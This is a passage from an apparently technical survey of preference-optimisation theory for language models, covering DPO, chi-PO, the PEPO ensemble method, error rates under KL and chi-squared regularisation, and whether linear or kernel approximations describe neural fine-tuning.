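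The same $\beta$ is a stronger penalty in $\chi$PO than in DPO, so $\chi$PO stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence. Row-by-row differences between the methods therefore partly reflect different strengths of regularisation. Comparing each method at its best setting is fairer, and the difference there is 0.7 points, well within the error. The experiment supports the claim that $\chi$PO is less sensitive to its settings, but not that it produces better summaries than a well-tuned DPO.

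### Combining policies trained on separate data

Both the supervised term and the $\chi$PO link need to know which responses the data cover. Developers who train on responses from other models often lack this information. Barla and colleagues therefore estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between several policies. Their method, PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization), splits the comparisons into $L$ disjoint subsets and trains one policy on each. The final policy is

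$$\pi_{\mathrm{out}}(y|x)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell\le L}\;\tilde\pi^\ell(y|x)\,e^{-\zeta^\ell(x)}.$$

The quantity $\zeta^\ell(x)$ is the average of $\log(\tilde\pi^\ell/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses to the same prompt in the other subsets. It puts the policies on a common scale, because comparisons determine implicit rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

If the data contain many comparisons of a response, the policies give similar estimates for it, so taking the minimum changes little, but with few comparisons the estimates scatter and the minimum is low. The number of comparisons affects the final policy through the fits, so the algorithm never has to compute the data source's probability of giving a response.

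In a test with three responses, Barla and colleagues drew 93% of the data from the best one, while the reference policy gave it a probability of only 0.025% and put nearly all the remaining probability on a worse response. $\chi$PO penalized the best response for its low reference probability and chose a worse one. PEPO found the best response once there were enough data. When the reference policy matched the data source, $\chi$PO and PEPO both did better than DPO.

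Each policy also uses a slightly modified DPO loss that reduces its confidence. For the proof, the modification turns a fitted win rate of $k$ wins in $m$ comparisons into $k/(m+2)$, so a response that won its only comparison gets a rate of 1/3 instead of 1. Under this rule, the probability that all $L$ policies overestimate a given pair's win rate is at most $e^{-2L/7}$. Applying this to every pair requires

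$$L\ge\tfrac72\log\!\big(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2/\delta\big),$$

where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of prompts and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of responses. A larger ensemble leaves each policy with less data, so $L$ should be as small as this condition allows. For 100 prompts with ten responses each and $\delta=0.05$, it allows no fewer than 43 policies.

The main theorem bounds the regularised gap relative to any comparison policy. Up to logarithmic factors and powers of $R_{\max}$, it is at most

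$$\sqrt{\frac{C_1(\pi^\dagger)\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2}{n}},$$

where $C_1$ now refers to the actual data source. A second bound shrinks faster in $n$ but contains $1/\beta$. Neither requires the developer to know $C_1(\pi^\dagger)$. To turn the first bound into one on true reward, one has to add $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\dagger\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so a reference policy that almost never gives the good responses still causes a loss unless $\beta$ is small.

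The theorem is tabular because its proof counts how often each pair of responses occurs in each subset. When the responses are complete language model outputs, $|\mathcal A|^2$ is extremely large, and almost every pair occurs once and so is in only one policy's training data. Even in the tabular case, the proof assumes that each policy can match the adjusted win rate of every pair separately. Three responses to a prompt form three pairs but have only two free probabilities, so the proof needs a further step.

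Linear rewards might avoid the dependence on the number of responses. In large samples, an estimate of one response's reward is about as likely to be too low as too high, so the probability that all $L$ policies overestimate it is about $2^{-L}$. For every feature direction to have at least one policy that does not overestimate the reward, the ensemble needs more than $2d$ policies, by Wendel's theorem on random points. At $d=100$, that means over 200 subsets. Barla and colleagues do not analyse this case and leave general model classes as an open problem.

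### PEPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters

For language models, Barla and colleagues simplify the method by using two to four policies, replacing the count-based adjustment with a constant, and taking the minimum at every token instead of over whole responses. They show that the token-level version is more pessimistic than the original, but they do not bound the additional error this causes.

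The policies share one frozen network and differ only in small sets of trained weights (LoRA adapters). Barla and colleagues trained every method on UltraFeedback. Llama-3-70B-Instruct compared each method's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts with the initial model's answers. At each method's best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons on an 8B Llama model, $\chi$PO 70.7% and DPO with a supervised term 69.7%. On Mistral-7B, they won 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%, respectively. Standard errors were 1.2 to 1.6 points.

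For Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, Barla and colleagues report win rates only as curves over training. On every model, DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's levelled off once the ensemble was large enough. Two policies sufficed for the 7B models and three for Llama. Larger ensembles did worse on Zephyr and Mistral, as the theory predicts when each policy trains on less data. Stopping DPO at its lowest evaluation loss did not solve the problem, because checkpoints with a higher loss often had better win rates.

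These results are encouraging but do not establish that pessimism caused the improvement. Combining several models can reduce errors even without taking a minimum, and the comparisons do not include an ensemble that averages the predictions of ordinary DPO policies. All runs used a single random seed. The policies also start from the same network, so they can agree on a response that none of the subsets covers, in which case the minimum gives no protection.

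Training took 3.6 hours per epoch for one policy on the 8B model and 0.9 hours for four policies on four processors, so the total computation was about the same. Generation takes more computation. An exact sampler proposes a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability that falls as the policies disagree more. After several epochs, it rejected almost every response, and an evaluation took about 80 hours, compared with 1.25 hours for the token-level version. The token-level version still has to run every policy for each token. PEPO also does not produce a single network, which makes it unsuitable as an intermediate training stage.

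### What each method requires

| | DPO with a supervised term | $\chi$PO | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the data source | A baseline policy that the data cover | The reference policy generated the responses | None |
| Model classes in the proof | Convex reward classes, including linear ones | Any class that contains the regularised optimum | Tabular only |
| Gap without knowing the coverage | $C^2/\sqrt n$ | $C_1/\sqrt n$ | $\sqrt{C_1\lvert\mathcal X\rvert\lvert\mathcal A\rvert^2/n}$, for the regularised gap |
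| Cost beyond DPO | A supervised loss | Almost none | Several policies at generation |

The rates omit the complexity of the class and factors exponential in the reward range. The coefficient $C$ for the supervised term is not a density ratio. If the reference policy is the baseline and generated the data, $C^2$ is at most $C_1$ by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, so the guarantee's dependence on coverage is at least as good as that of $\chi$PO. Barla and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They compare the methods in one place as if $C$ equalled $C_1$, which makes the required number of preference comparisons grow as $C_1^4$, but they give a rate in a footnote that corresponds to $C_1^2$.

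In the tabular case, $\chi$PO without knowledge of the coverage needs a number of comparisons proportional to $C_1^2|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|$, while PEPO needs a number proportional to $C_1|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2$. If we ignore the exponential factors, which favour PEPO, PEPO's bound is smaller only if $C_1$ exceeds the number of responses, $|\mathcal A|$. PEPO's theoretical advantage is mainly that it works when the data source is unknown. When developers generated the data with the reference policy and the comparison policy is well covered, $\chi$PO's bound grows more slowly with the number of responses.

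*Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (2024) by Ji and colleagues also gives a single-policy guarantee. According to Huang and colleagues, it requires an unusual realisability assumption and has to solve about $1/\varepsilon^2$ DPO-like problems in succession, or about 100 for a gap of $\varepsilon = 0.1$. It also generates new responses during training, so it takes more computation than DPO. Barla and colleagues know of no DPO-like method with a single-policy guarantee for general policy classes when the data source is unknown.

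## Error rates under the KL-regularised objective

Some error bounds for similar methods shrink as $1/\sqrt n$ and others as $1/n$, like the two rates that Nika and colleagues give for the two-stage method and DPO. The difference usually comes from the measure of success or the proof, and much less often from the algorithm. The regularised objective is flat near its optimum, so a reward error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ lowers the objective by only order $d/n$. A bound is of order $1/\sqrt n$ if success is measured by true reward, or if it is measured by the regularised gap but the proof doesn't use this flatness.

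### The regularised gap as a KL divergence

Let $J(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi[r^*]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, with the divergence averaged over prompts. By the derivation of the closed form, $J(\pi)$ is a constant minus $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)$, and this divergence is zero at $\pi=\pi^*_\beta$. Hence

$$J(\pi^*_\beta)-J(\pi)=\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta).$$

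The identity holds for every policy and every reward, linear or not. It gives the gap to the unrestricted optimum $\pi^*_\beta$, so if the policy class does not contain $\pi^*_\beta$, the gap stays above zero however many comparisons there are.

Suppose two responses have equal reference probabilities and rewards that differ by 1. At $\beta=1$ the optimum gives the better response a probability of 73.1%. A fit that overestimates the difference by 0.1 raises this to 75.0%. The expected true reward rises by 0.019, but the KL penalty rises by slightly more, which leaves a regularised gap of 0.00095. Halving the error halves the change in reward but cuts the gap to a quarter.

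The slower rate comes from a different route. Write $e=r^*-\hat r$ for the reward error. Because $\hat\pi$ maximises the fitted objective,

$$J(\pi^*_\beta)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb E_{\pi^*_\beta}[e]-\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[e].$$

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that earlier proofs proceed as for an ordinary bandit, bounding the size of each expectation separately, which gives $1/\sqrt n$. In the example, each expectation is about 0.07 in size, but their difference is only 0.0019 because the two policies are so close that the errors nearly cancel. The usual pessimism argument, which *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* uses to obtain its guarantees, also loses this cancellation because it keeps only the term with $\pi^*_\beta$, which is linear in the error. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards a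 Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* that the resulting bound cannot shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$ on any data set, as long as the target policy's average features differ from the baseline.

### The fast rate for linear softmax policies

Assume that the reward and the policy share their features and that the norm caps do not bind. Let $h=\hat\omega-\omega^*$. The policy parameter is then off by $h/\beta$. For softmax policies with common features, the KL divergence is the remainder of a first-order Taylor expansion of $\log Z$, and the second derivative of $\log Z$ is a variance. Therefore

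$$J(\pi^*_\beta)-J(\hat\pi)=\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}\big(h^\top\phi\big),$$

where $\pi_t$ is a softmax policy whose parameter lies between the true and the fitted one, and the variance is taken at each prompt and then averaged. One factor of $1/\beta$ has disappeared, since the squared parameter error contributes $1/\beta^2$ and the objective multiplies the divergence by $\beta$.

The regression bound controls $\|h\|_\Sigma^2$. If both responses in every pair come from the reference policy, this is twice the variance of $h^\top\phi$ under that policy (in large samples). With the relative condition number $\kappa_t=\kappa(\pi_t,\pi_t)$, the gap is therefore at most

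$$\frac{\kappa_t\,\|h\|_\Sigma^2}{4\beta}\;\approx\;\frac{\kappa_t\,d}{4\gamma\beta n}.$$

When the rewards differ by much less than both 1 and $\beta$, the curvature $\gamma$ is about 1/4 and $\kappa_t$ is about 1, so the gap is about $d/(\beta n)$.

The regression bound holds for any list of pairs, dividing by $\beta$ requires realisability, and the Taylor expansion requires nothing further. Only the last step, which replaces the variance under $\pi_t$ with the variance under the data, requires the data to cover $\pi_t$. Because $\pi_t$ depends on the labels, the safe assumption is that the data cover every policy in the class, with the same coefficient $\max_\pi\kappa(\pi,\pi)$ that Zhou and colleagues have for DPO.

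There are two ways to avoid that assumption. First, if the true and fitted rewards have range at most $R$, every $\pi_t$ has a density ratio of at most $e^{R/\beta}$ to the reference policy, so $\kappa_t\le e^{R/\beta}$, which is exponential in $R/\beta$. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) includes a bound of this form, for preference data and without pessimism, in its comparison of results and credits it to Wu and colleagues. Second, once the reward error is below $\beta$ on every response, $\pi_t$ gives no response more than $e^2$ times its probability under $\pi^*_\beta$. The data then only need to cover $\pi^*_\beta$, but reducing the error to that level requires accurate reward estimates on every response.

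### Choosing $\beta$ for true reward

To return to true reward, add the penalty terms back. For any comparison policy $\pi^\dagger$,

$$V(\pi^\dagger)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[J(\pi^*_\beta)-J(\hat\pi)\big]+\beta K,\qquad K=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\dagger\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The term $\beta K$ is the bias from the penalty, and more data do not reduce it. If the regularised gap is approximately $d/(\beta n)$, the total is smallest at $\beta=\sqrt{d/(nK)}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{dK/n}$. With this choice of $\beta$, the error in true reward therefore falls at the slow rate $1/\sqrt{n}$ rather than the fast rate $1/n$.

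The table uses $n=10{,}000$, $d=100$ and $K=1$, which is the divergence of a policy that always gives a response with reference probability 37%. Two columns come from a test problem with 100 prompts, each with two equally likely and equally good responses and one parameter for their reward difference. (Half of the comparisons pair a response with itself, which leaves 50 useful ones per prompt.)

| $\beta$ | Typical log-odds error, test problem | $d/(\beta n)$ | Expected regularised gap, test problem | Bias $\beta K$ | Approximate bound on true reward gap |
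|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 28 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The approximation is excellent at $\beta=1$, three times too large at $\beta=0.1$ and about 150 times too large at $\beta=0.01$. It fails once the log-odds errors exceed 1, which happens when $\beta$ falls to about $\sqrt{d/n}$. Beyond that point the policy already puts nearly all its probability on one response, and a larger error in the log odds changes little. Equal rewards also flatter a small $\beta$, because picking either response costs no reward. If one response is better by 0.2, the policy at $\beta=0.01$ picks the wrong one about 24% of the time, and the gap is about 0.05. This is in line with a slow-rate bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}=0.1$. With good coverage, the regularised gap is thus of order

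$$\min\Big\{\frac{d}{\beta n},\ \sqrt{\frac dn}\Big\},$$

and the last row of the table is far too pessimistic about small values of $\beta$.

With poor coverage, the formula instead underestimates the gap. In the earlier example of a response with reference probability 0.001 whose reward the fit overestimates by 1, the regularised gap at $\beta=0.1$ is 0.64, but using the variance under the reference policy gives 0.005. The fitted policy nearly always gives this response, so most of the path from the true to the fitted parameter runs through policies that the data cover poorly. The best $\beta$ for true reward is about where the quadratic approximation stops working, so the calculation gives the right order only if coverage holds for other reasons.

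### Lower bounds and a second batch of labels

The paper by Zhao and colleagues (2024) contains a lower bound for both numerical rewards and preferences. If the reward class has the complexity of a $d$-dimensional linear one, the number of labels needed in the worst case is at least of order

$$\min\Big\{\frac{d}{\beta\varepsilon},\ \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\}.$$

The fast rate therefore helps only for accuracies $\varepsilon$ finer than $\beta$. At $d=100$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the two terms are 100,000 and 1,000,000.

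Their algorithm comes close to this bound, but it is not offline. It collects a first batch of labels on responses from the reference policy, fits a reward, trains an intermediate policy and then collects a second batch on that policy's responses. For preferences the batch sizes are of order

$$e^R\,\frac{dD^2}{\beta^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad e^R\,\frac{d}{\beta\varepsilon},$$

where $D^2$ measures how well the reference policy covers every response and is of order $d$ at best. The first batch brings the reward error below $\beta$ everywhere, so that the intermediate policy resembles both the optimum and the final policy. The second batch then measures rewards where those policies put their probability. Coverage affects only the first batch, which does not depend on $\varepsilon$. It can still be the larger one. For the same $d$, $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$, with $D^2=100$ and leaving out $e^R$,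 the first batch has 1,000,000 labels and the second 100,000. The second becomes the larger only for $\varepsilon$ below 0.001.

Without the second batch the method is offline, and the requirement becomes $dD^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$ with coverage of all policies.

### What pessimism adds to the fast rate

Zhao and colleagues (2025) reduce this to coverage of the optimal policy. For linear rewards, their algorithm is essentially the method in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that penalises each response separately. That paper proved only the slow rate, so the improvement comes from the proof.

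Let $X=\tilde r-r^*$ be the error of the lowered reward. With high probability $X\le0$ for every response, after removing a constant for each prompt. The policies between the optimum and the learned policy have the form $\pi_t\propto\pi^*_\beta\,e^{tX/\beta}$. As $t$ grows, probability moves towards responses with $X$ near zero, whose errors are the smallest. The mean squared error under $\pi_t$ is therefore largest at $t=0$, and

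$$J(\pi^*_\beta)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac1{2\beta}\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*_\beta}[X^2].$$

The derivative of $\mathbb E_{\pi_t}[X^2]$ is $1/\beta$ times the covariance of $X$ and $X^2$, which is never positive when $X\le0$. Without pessimism, $X$ can be positive, so the argument fails.

With preference data and a fixed reward range, the result requires on the order of $dD^2_{\pi^*}/(\beta\varepsilon)$ comparisons. For linear rewards, $D^2_{\pi^*}$ is the average squared feature coverage of the optimal policy's responses, measured relative to the reference policy's average features at each prompt. This average equals $d$ when the optimal policy matches the data, so the bound becomes $d^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$, a factor of $d$ above the direct derivation with $\kappa_t=1$. At $n=10{,}000$, $d=100$ and $\beta=1$, it gives a gap of 1, compared with 0.01 from the direct derivation. Pessimism improves the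 guarantee when coverage is uneven but can worsen it when coverage is good.

The matching lower bound multiplies the 2024 one by $C^*$, a cap on the optimal policy's density ratio. Covering the optimum is thus necessary as well as sufficient for the fast rate, although the coefficients in the two bounds differ. (For preferences, the theorem prints $(C^*)^2$ in the slow term, where the proof supports $C^*$.)

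Ji and colleagues settle the tabular case up to logarithms, for numerical rewards. With $S$ prompts, $A$ responses to each and density ratio $C$, the best achievable gap is of order

$$\min\Big\{\frac{SAC}{\beta n},\ \sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}\Big\}.$$

The error rate changes from one form to the other at $\beta=\sqrt{SAC/n}$. With $d=SA$ and $C=1$, this threshold has the same expression as in the linear derivation. Ji and colleagues penalise each response separately, based on how often it occurs, and improve on the general bound by a factor of $SA$.

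The slow term has an extra factor of $\sqrt A$ compared with the known rate for true reward, $\sqrt{SC/n}$, but a vanishing penalty does not necessarily make the problem harder, because $C$ refers to a different policy in each rate. Suppose $A = 300$ responses have equal reference probabilities and 100 of them tie for best. Under the ordinary objective, a policy that picks one of the best has a density ratio of 300, so $C = 300$. The regularised optimum spreads its probability over all 100, even as $\beta$ goes to zero, so its density ratio is 3 and $AC = 900$. The two rates are therefore of similar size.

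### Other penalties

The KL divergence averages $f(z)=z\log z$ over the reference policy, where $z$ is the density ratio. Its second derivative $1/z$ becomes small at large ratios, which is why the data must cover the policies the learner moves towards. Zhao and colleagues (2025) also study penalties with $f''\ge\alpha>0$ everywhere. The regularised gap is then at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha\beta}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]$$

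after removing prompt constants, which is of order $d/(\alpha\beta n)$. There is no coverage coefficient and no need for pessimism, and a lower bound matches. Both results extend to preferences. The $\chi^2$ penalty $\tfrac12(C_1-1)$ qualifies with $\alpha=1$, and so does the combined penalty of $\chi$PO.

Coverage returns with the conversion to true reward. The bias is now $\tfrac\beta2\big(C_1(\pi^\dagger)-1\big)$, and the best $\beta$ gives a total of

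$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\,(C_1(\pi^\dagger)-1)}{n}},$$

the same dependence on coverage and sample size that Huang and colleagues prove for $\chi$PO. For a policy that always gives a response with reference probability 1%, this is 1.41 at $d/n=0.01$. The corresponding KL calculation gives 0.43, but only by assuming $\kappa_t=1$, which data with so few examples of the response do not ensure.

In simulations with numerical rewards, the KL-regularised gap fell roughly as $1/n$ and was larger when the data covered the optimum poorly. With the $\chi^2$ penalty, the curves for different data policies nearly coincided. The simulations included problems with two responses, a linear problem with 100 responses and 20 features, and a task using images of handwritten digits. They therefore test the formulas on small problems, not on language model training.

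The forward KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, swaps the two policies and mainly penalises a policy for assigning low probability to responses that the reference policy gives. Its function $-\log z$ has even less curvature at large ratios, and earlier bounds for it were of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. In *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) obtain $1/\varepsilon$ with a pessimistic method. In the tabular case, their method needs samples of order $C^2SA/(\beta\varepsilon)$, while the lower bound is $SA/(\beta\varepsilon)$, so the optimal dependence on coverage is open. Their results cover only numerical rewards, and the slow rate again applies when regularisation is weak.

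| Result | Labels for a regularised gap $\varepsilon$ | What the data must cover | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (2024), two batches | $dD^2/\beta^2+d/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | Every response | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues (2025), KL with pessimism | $dD^2_{\pi^*}/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | The optimal policy | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues (2025), strongly convex penalty | $d/(\alpha\beta\varepsilon)$ | Nothing further | Yes |
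| Ji and colleagues, tabular KL | $SAC/(\beta\varepsilon)$ for $\varepsilon\le\beta$ | The optimal policy | No |
| Zhao and colleagues (2026), tabular forward KL | $C^2SA/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | The optimal policy | No |

The table leaves out logarithms and factors that depend on the reward range. For multi-step decisions, *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) studies Q-learning. Existing fast-rate proofs do not cover this method because they work backwards from the last step, and Q-learning updates its estimates in a different order.

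### Which gap to minimise

Zhao and colleagues (2024) justify the penalty as protection against overfitting, since a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may fill its answers with emoji or bold text. On this view the penalty addresses errors in $\hat r$, which disappear with unlimited data. Even then, the regularised objective ranks $\pi^*_\beta$ above policies with higher true reward. A developer who uses the penalty for this reason should therefore measure true reward and reduce $\beta$ as the data grow, which gives the $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

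Keeping the policy close to the reference can also be desirable for its own sake, for example to keep its answers varied. Annotators who compare two responses at a time cannot express a preference for variety, so a reward fitted to their labels cannot include it. Staying close may also preserve abilities of the starting model that the prompts never test. If the penalty is meant to preserve such properties, $\pi^*_\beta$ is the right target and $d/(\beta n)$ is the relevant rate. The weight $\beta$ is then a judgement about how much reward a unit of KL divergence is worth. The comparisons contain no information about this, and tuning $\beta$ for the highest benchmark score would defeat the purpose of the penalty.

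Even then, a regularised gap needs a scale. The untrained reference policy has a gap of about $\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(r^*)/(2\beta)$ when $\beta$ is large. For two equally likely responses with rewards 0 and 1, this is about 0.12 at $\beta=1$ and 0.0125 at $\beta=10$, although the reference policy falls short by 0.5 in true reward either way. Dividing the fast rate by this gap gives the share of the possible improvement that estimation error loses:

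$$\frac{d/(\beta n)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(r^*)/(2\beta)}=\frac{2d}{n\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(r^*)}.$$

The weight $\beta$ cancels, and at $d/n=0.01$ the loss is 8% under both penalties. A larger $\beta$ shrinks the regularised gap because there is less to gain from training. At $\beta=10$, a policy with a gap of 0.01 is hardly better than an untrained one.

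## How far the results apply to neural language models

Some of the linear theory holds unchanged for neural networks because the proofs don't use linearity. Examples are the formula that expresses the regularised gap as a KL divergence and the Cauchy-Schwarz bound on a policy's reward error. A lower bound for linear rewards also applies to every class that contains them, including the rewards that a large network can represent.

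The upper bounds on the number of comparisons assume known features, far fewer parameters than comparisons, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and exact optimisation. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model satisfies none of these assumptions exactly.

### Training only the last layer

The linear theorems apply to a neural reward model if developers train only its last layer, as Zhu and colleagues assume, and the true reward is linear in the frozen activations. Freezing the earlier layers does not ensure the second condition.

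Policies are harder. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, write that linear softmax policies include language models in which only the last layer is trained. This is true of a single token. A whole response has the log-probability

$$\log\pi_W(y|x)=\sum_t\Big[w_{y_t}^\top h_t-\log\sum_v e^{w_v^\top h_t}\Big],$$

where $h_t$ is the frozen activation before token $t$ and $w_v$ is the last-layer weight vector of token $v$. The normalising terms depend on the earlier tokens of the response. They therefore differ between the two responses of a comparison and don't cancel in the DPO loss.

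A small example shows the consequence. Let the vocabulary contain two tokens, A and B, and let every response have two tokens, the first chosen by a fair coin flip. The frozen activation is 1 after A and 0 after B. A single trainable weight $w$ multiplies the activation to give the logit of A, the logit of B is always zero, and the reference policy has $w=0$. If an annotator prefers BB to AB, the DPO loss at $\beta=1$ is

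$$\log(3+e^w)-\log(1+e^w).$$

The loss has second derivative $3/16-1/4=-1/16$ at $w=0$, so it is not convex. The same is true for every $\beta$ below 2. The linear theorems therefore do not cover DPO on the last layer of an ordinary language model, even though the features are fixed.

### Small changes to all the weights

Developers usually train many layers, often through low-rank adapters (LoRA), which restrict the change in each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices. The linear theory could still be a good approximation if the weights $\theta$ stay close to their initial values $\theta_0$. In that case

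$$\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\approx\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)+g(x,y)^\top(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability at $\theta_0$. DPO is then a logistic regression again, with $g$ as the known features and $\beta(\theta-\theta_0)$ as the coefficient vector $w$. The inner products of these gradients form the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and theorists call this the kernel or lazy regime.

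The linear theory should describe training best when regularisation is strong, meaning $\beta$ is large. To reach a coefficient vector $w$, the weights must move by $w/\beta$. If the gradient of the log-probability changes at a rate of at most $L$, the neglected term is at most $L\|w\|^2/(2\beta^2)$. Multiplying by $\beta$ shows that the error in the implicit reward is at most $L\|w\|^2/(2\beta)$. For the same $w$, this bound is ten times as large at $\beta=0.01$ as at $\beta=0.1$.

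Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the approximation on 14 classification tasks with RoBERTa-base, a small language model trained to fill in masked words. They trained on 16 or 64 examples per class and compared ordinary fine-tuning with a kernel method that uses the initial gradients as fixed features. Some of the accuracies, in percent:

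| Task | Fine-tuning, 16 | Kernel, 16 | Fine-tuning, 64 | Kernel, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 89.0 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Question type (TREC) | 80.3 | 56.0 | 93.2 | 77.8 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 65.7 | 57.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 59.2 | 53.0 | 68.7 | 60.4 |

The kernel performed almost as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. Malladi and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning itself stayed near the linear regime on 8. They set the thresholds by hand, and a task could pass if the linearised model recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning. That is a lenient standard for relying on the linear theory's error rates. On both entailment tasks in the table, the kernel fell further behind fine-tuning as the training set grew.

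Malladi and colleagues attribute the failures to unsuitable prompts. The prompt for classifying question types, for example, was only a colon. A good prompt turns the task into something like filling in a missing word, which the model has already learned to do, so the weights need to change only a little. They prove that a very wide network stays in the kernel regime if the pretrained model already solves the task, meaning that the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output vanishes before fine-tuning begins.

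Preference training does not meet this condition. DPO starts with an implicit reward of zero for every response, so it gives each response in a comparison a 50% chance of being preferred. The slope of the loss with respect to the implicit reward difference is then $-1/2$, however wide the network is. A reward model with a new, randomly initialised output layer doesn't meet the condition either, as Malladi and colleagues point out for such classifiers. Preference training might still be nearly linear, but this theorem gives no reason to expect it. Foster and colleagues cite Malladi and colleagues' study as some evidence that post-training operates in the kernel regime, but that evidence comes from at most a few hundred labelled examples per task, and preference data sets often contain tens of thousands of comparisons.

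One can also force the weights to stay close. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to a squared loss. Let $R_0$ be the initial prediction error, and let $K$ and $K'$ bound how fast the outputs and their gradients change with the weights. After training time $t$, the outputs of the network and of its linearised version differ by at most

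$$2K^2R_0\Big(\frac{4K'R_0}{\lambda}+1\Big)\Big(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\Big).$$

As the penalty goes to zero, this bound approaches $4K^2K'R_0^2\,t^2$. With a penalty, the bound grows linearly in $t$ instead of quadratically, which matters in long runs, but it never levels off. It therefore guarantees linear behaviour of the model only for a limited time and is not useful for training to convergence.

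The penalty also differs from the one in preference training, which uses the KL divergence. Near the reference policy, the KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^\top\mathcal F(\theta-\theta_0)$, where $\mathcal F$ is the Fisher information matrix of the policy. The KL penalty hardly restrains the weights in directions that barely affect the reference model's own responses, so a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small change in the weights.

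*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to explain why reinforcement learning makes language models more confident. It attributes the effect to the models' internal features being highly similar across different inputs. This kind of analysis can recompute the kernel after every step, and a first-order expansion is accurate if the step is small enough. The sample complexity theorems rely on the much stronger assumption that the features stay the same throughout training.

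### Low-rank structure in the outputs

The language model's output is another possible source of linear features. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) uses a matrix of the model's logits. Each row corresponds to a prompt or other opening text, and each column to a possible continuation followed by a candidate next token. If this matrix has rank $r$, each entry is the inner product of a vector of $r$ numbers for its row and a vector of $r$ numbers for its column.

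The measured matrices are only approximately low-rank. The $i$-th singular value falls roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha=0.536$ for the model OLMo-7b. Above the threshold $\alpha=1/2$, a fixed rank achieves a given relative accuracy no matter how large the matrix becomes, but just above the threshold that rank can be enormous. If the OLMo-7b power law held exactly and continued indefinitely, capturing half of the sum of the squared singular values would take a rank of about 8,600, and capturing 90% would take a rank of about 40 trillion.

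Squared error may be too strict a measure, since many errors in the logits barely change the probabilities. Golowich and colleagues also found that the average KL divergence between the model and its low-rank approximations fell steadily as the rank rose from 5 to 500. In a more direct test, they generated 15-token continuations of a prompt by combining the model's outputs on other prompts, some of which were random strings of tokens. This came closer to the model's own distribution than an earlier training checkpoint did. The low-rank structure was absent from the untrained network and appeared early in pretraining.

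A sample complexity theorem requires features that remain valid while the policy changes, but a low-rank factorisation describes one fixed model. Suppose that fine-tuning preserves both the prompt features $u(x)$ and the response features $v(y)$. The implicit reward then has the form $u(x)^\top\Theta\,v(y)$, which is linear in the unknown matrix $\Theta$. At rank $r$, this matrix has $r^2$ parameters, which is 2,500 at rank 50 and 250,000 at rank 500. Golowich and colleagues found that different models share much of the structure on the prompt side, which supports the assumption about $u(x)$. Shared structure on the response side is a separate assumption.

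Even models of exactly low rank may be hard to learn from samples. Golowich and colleagues prove that such models can encode noisy parity, which researchers believe no efficient algorithm can learn from samples. Their own learning algorithm instead uses logits queried from the model, which contain much more information than annotators' comparisons. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) continues this line of work.

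### The number of parameters

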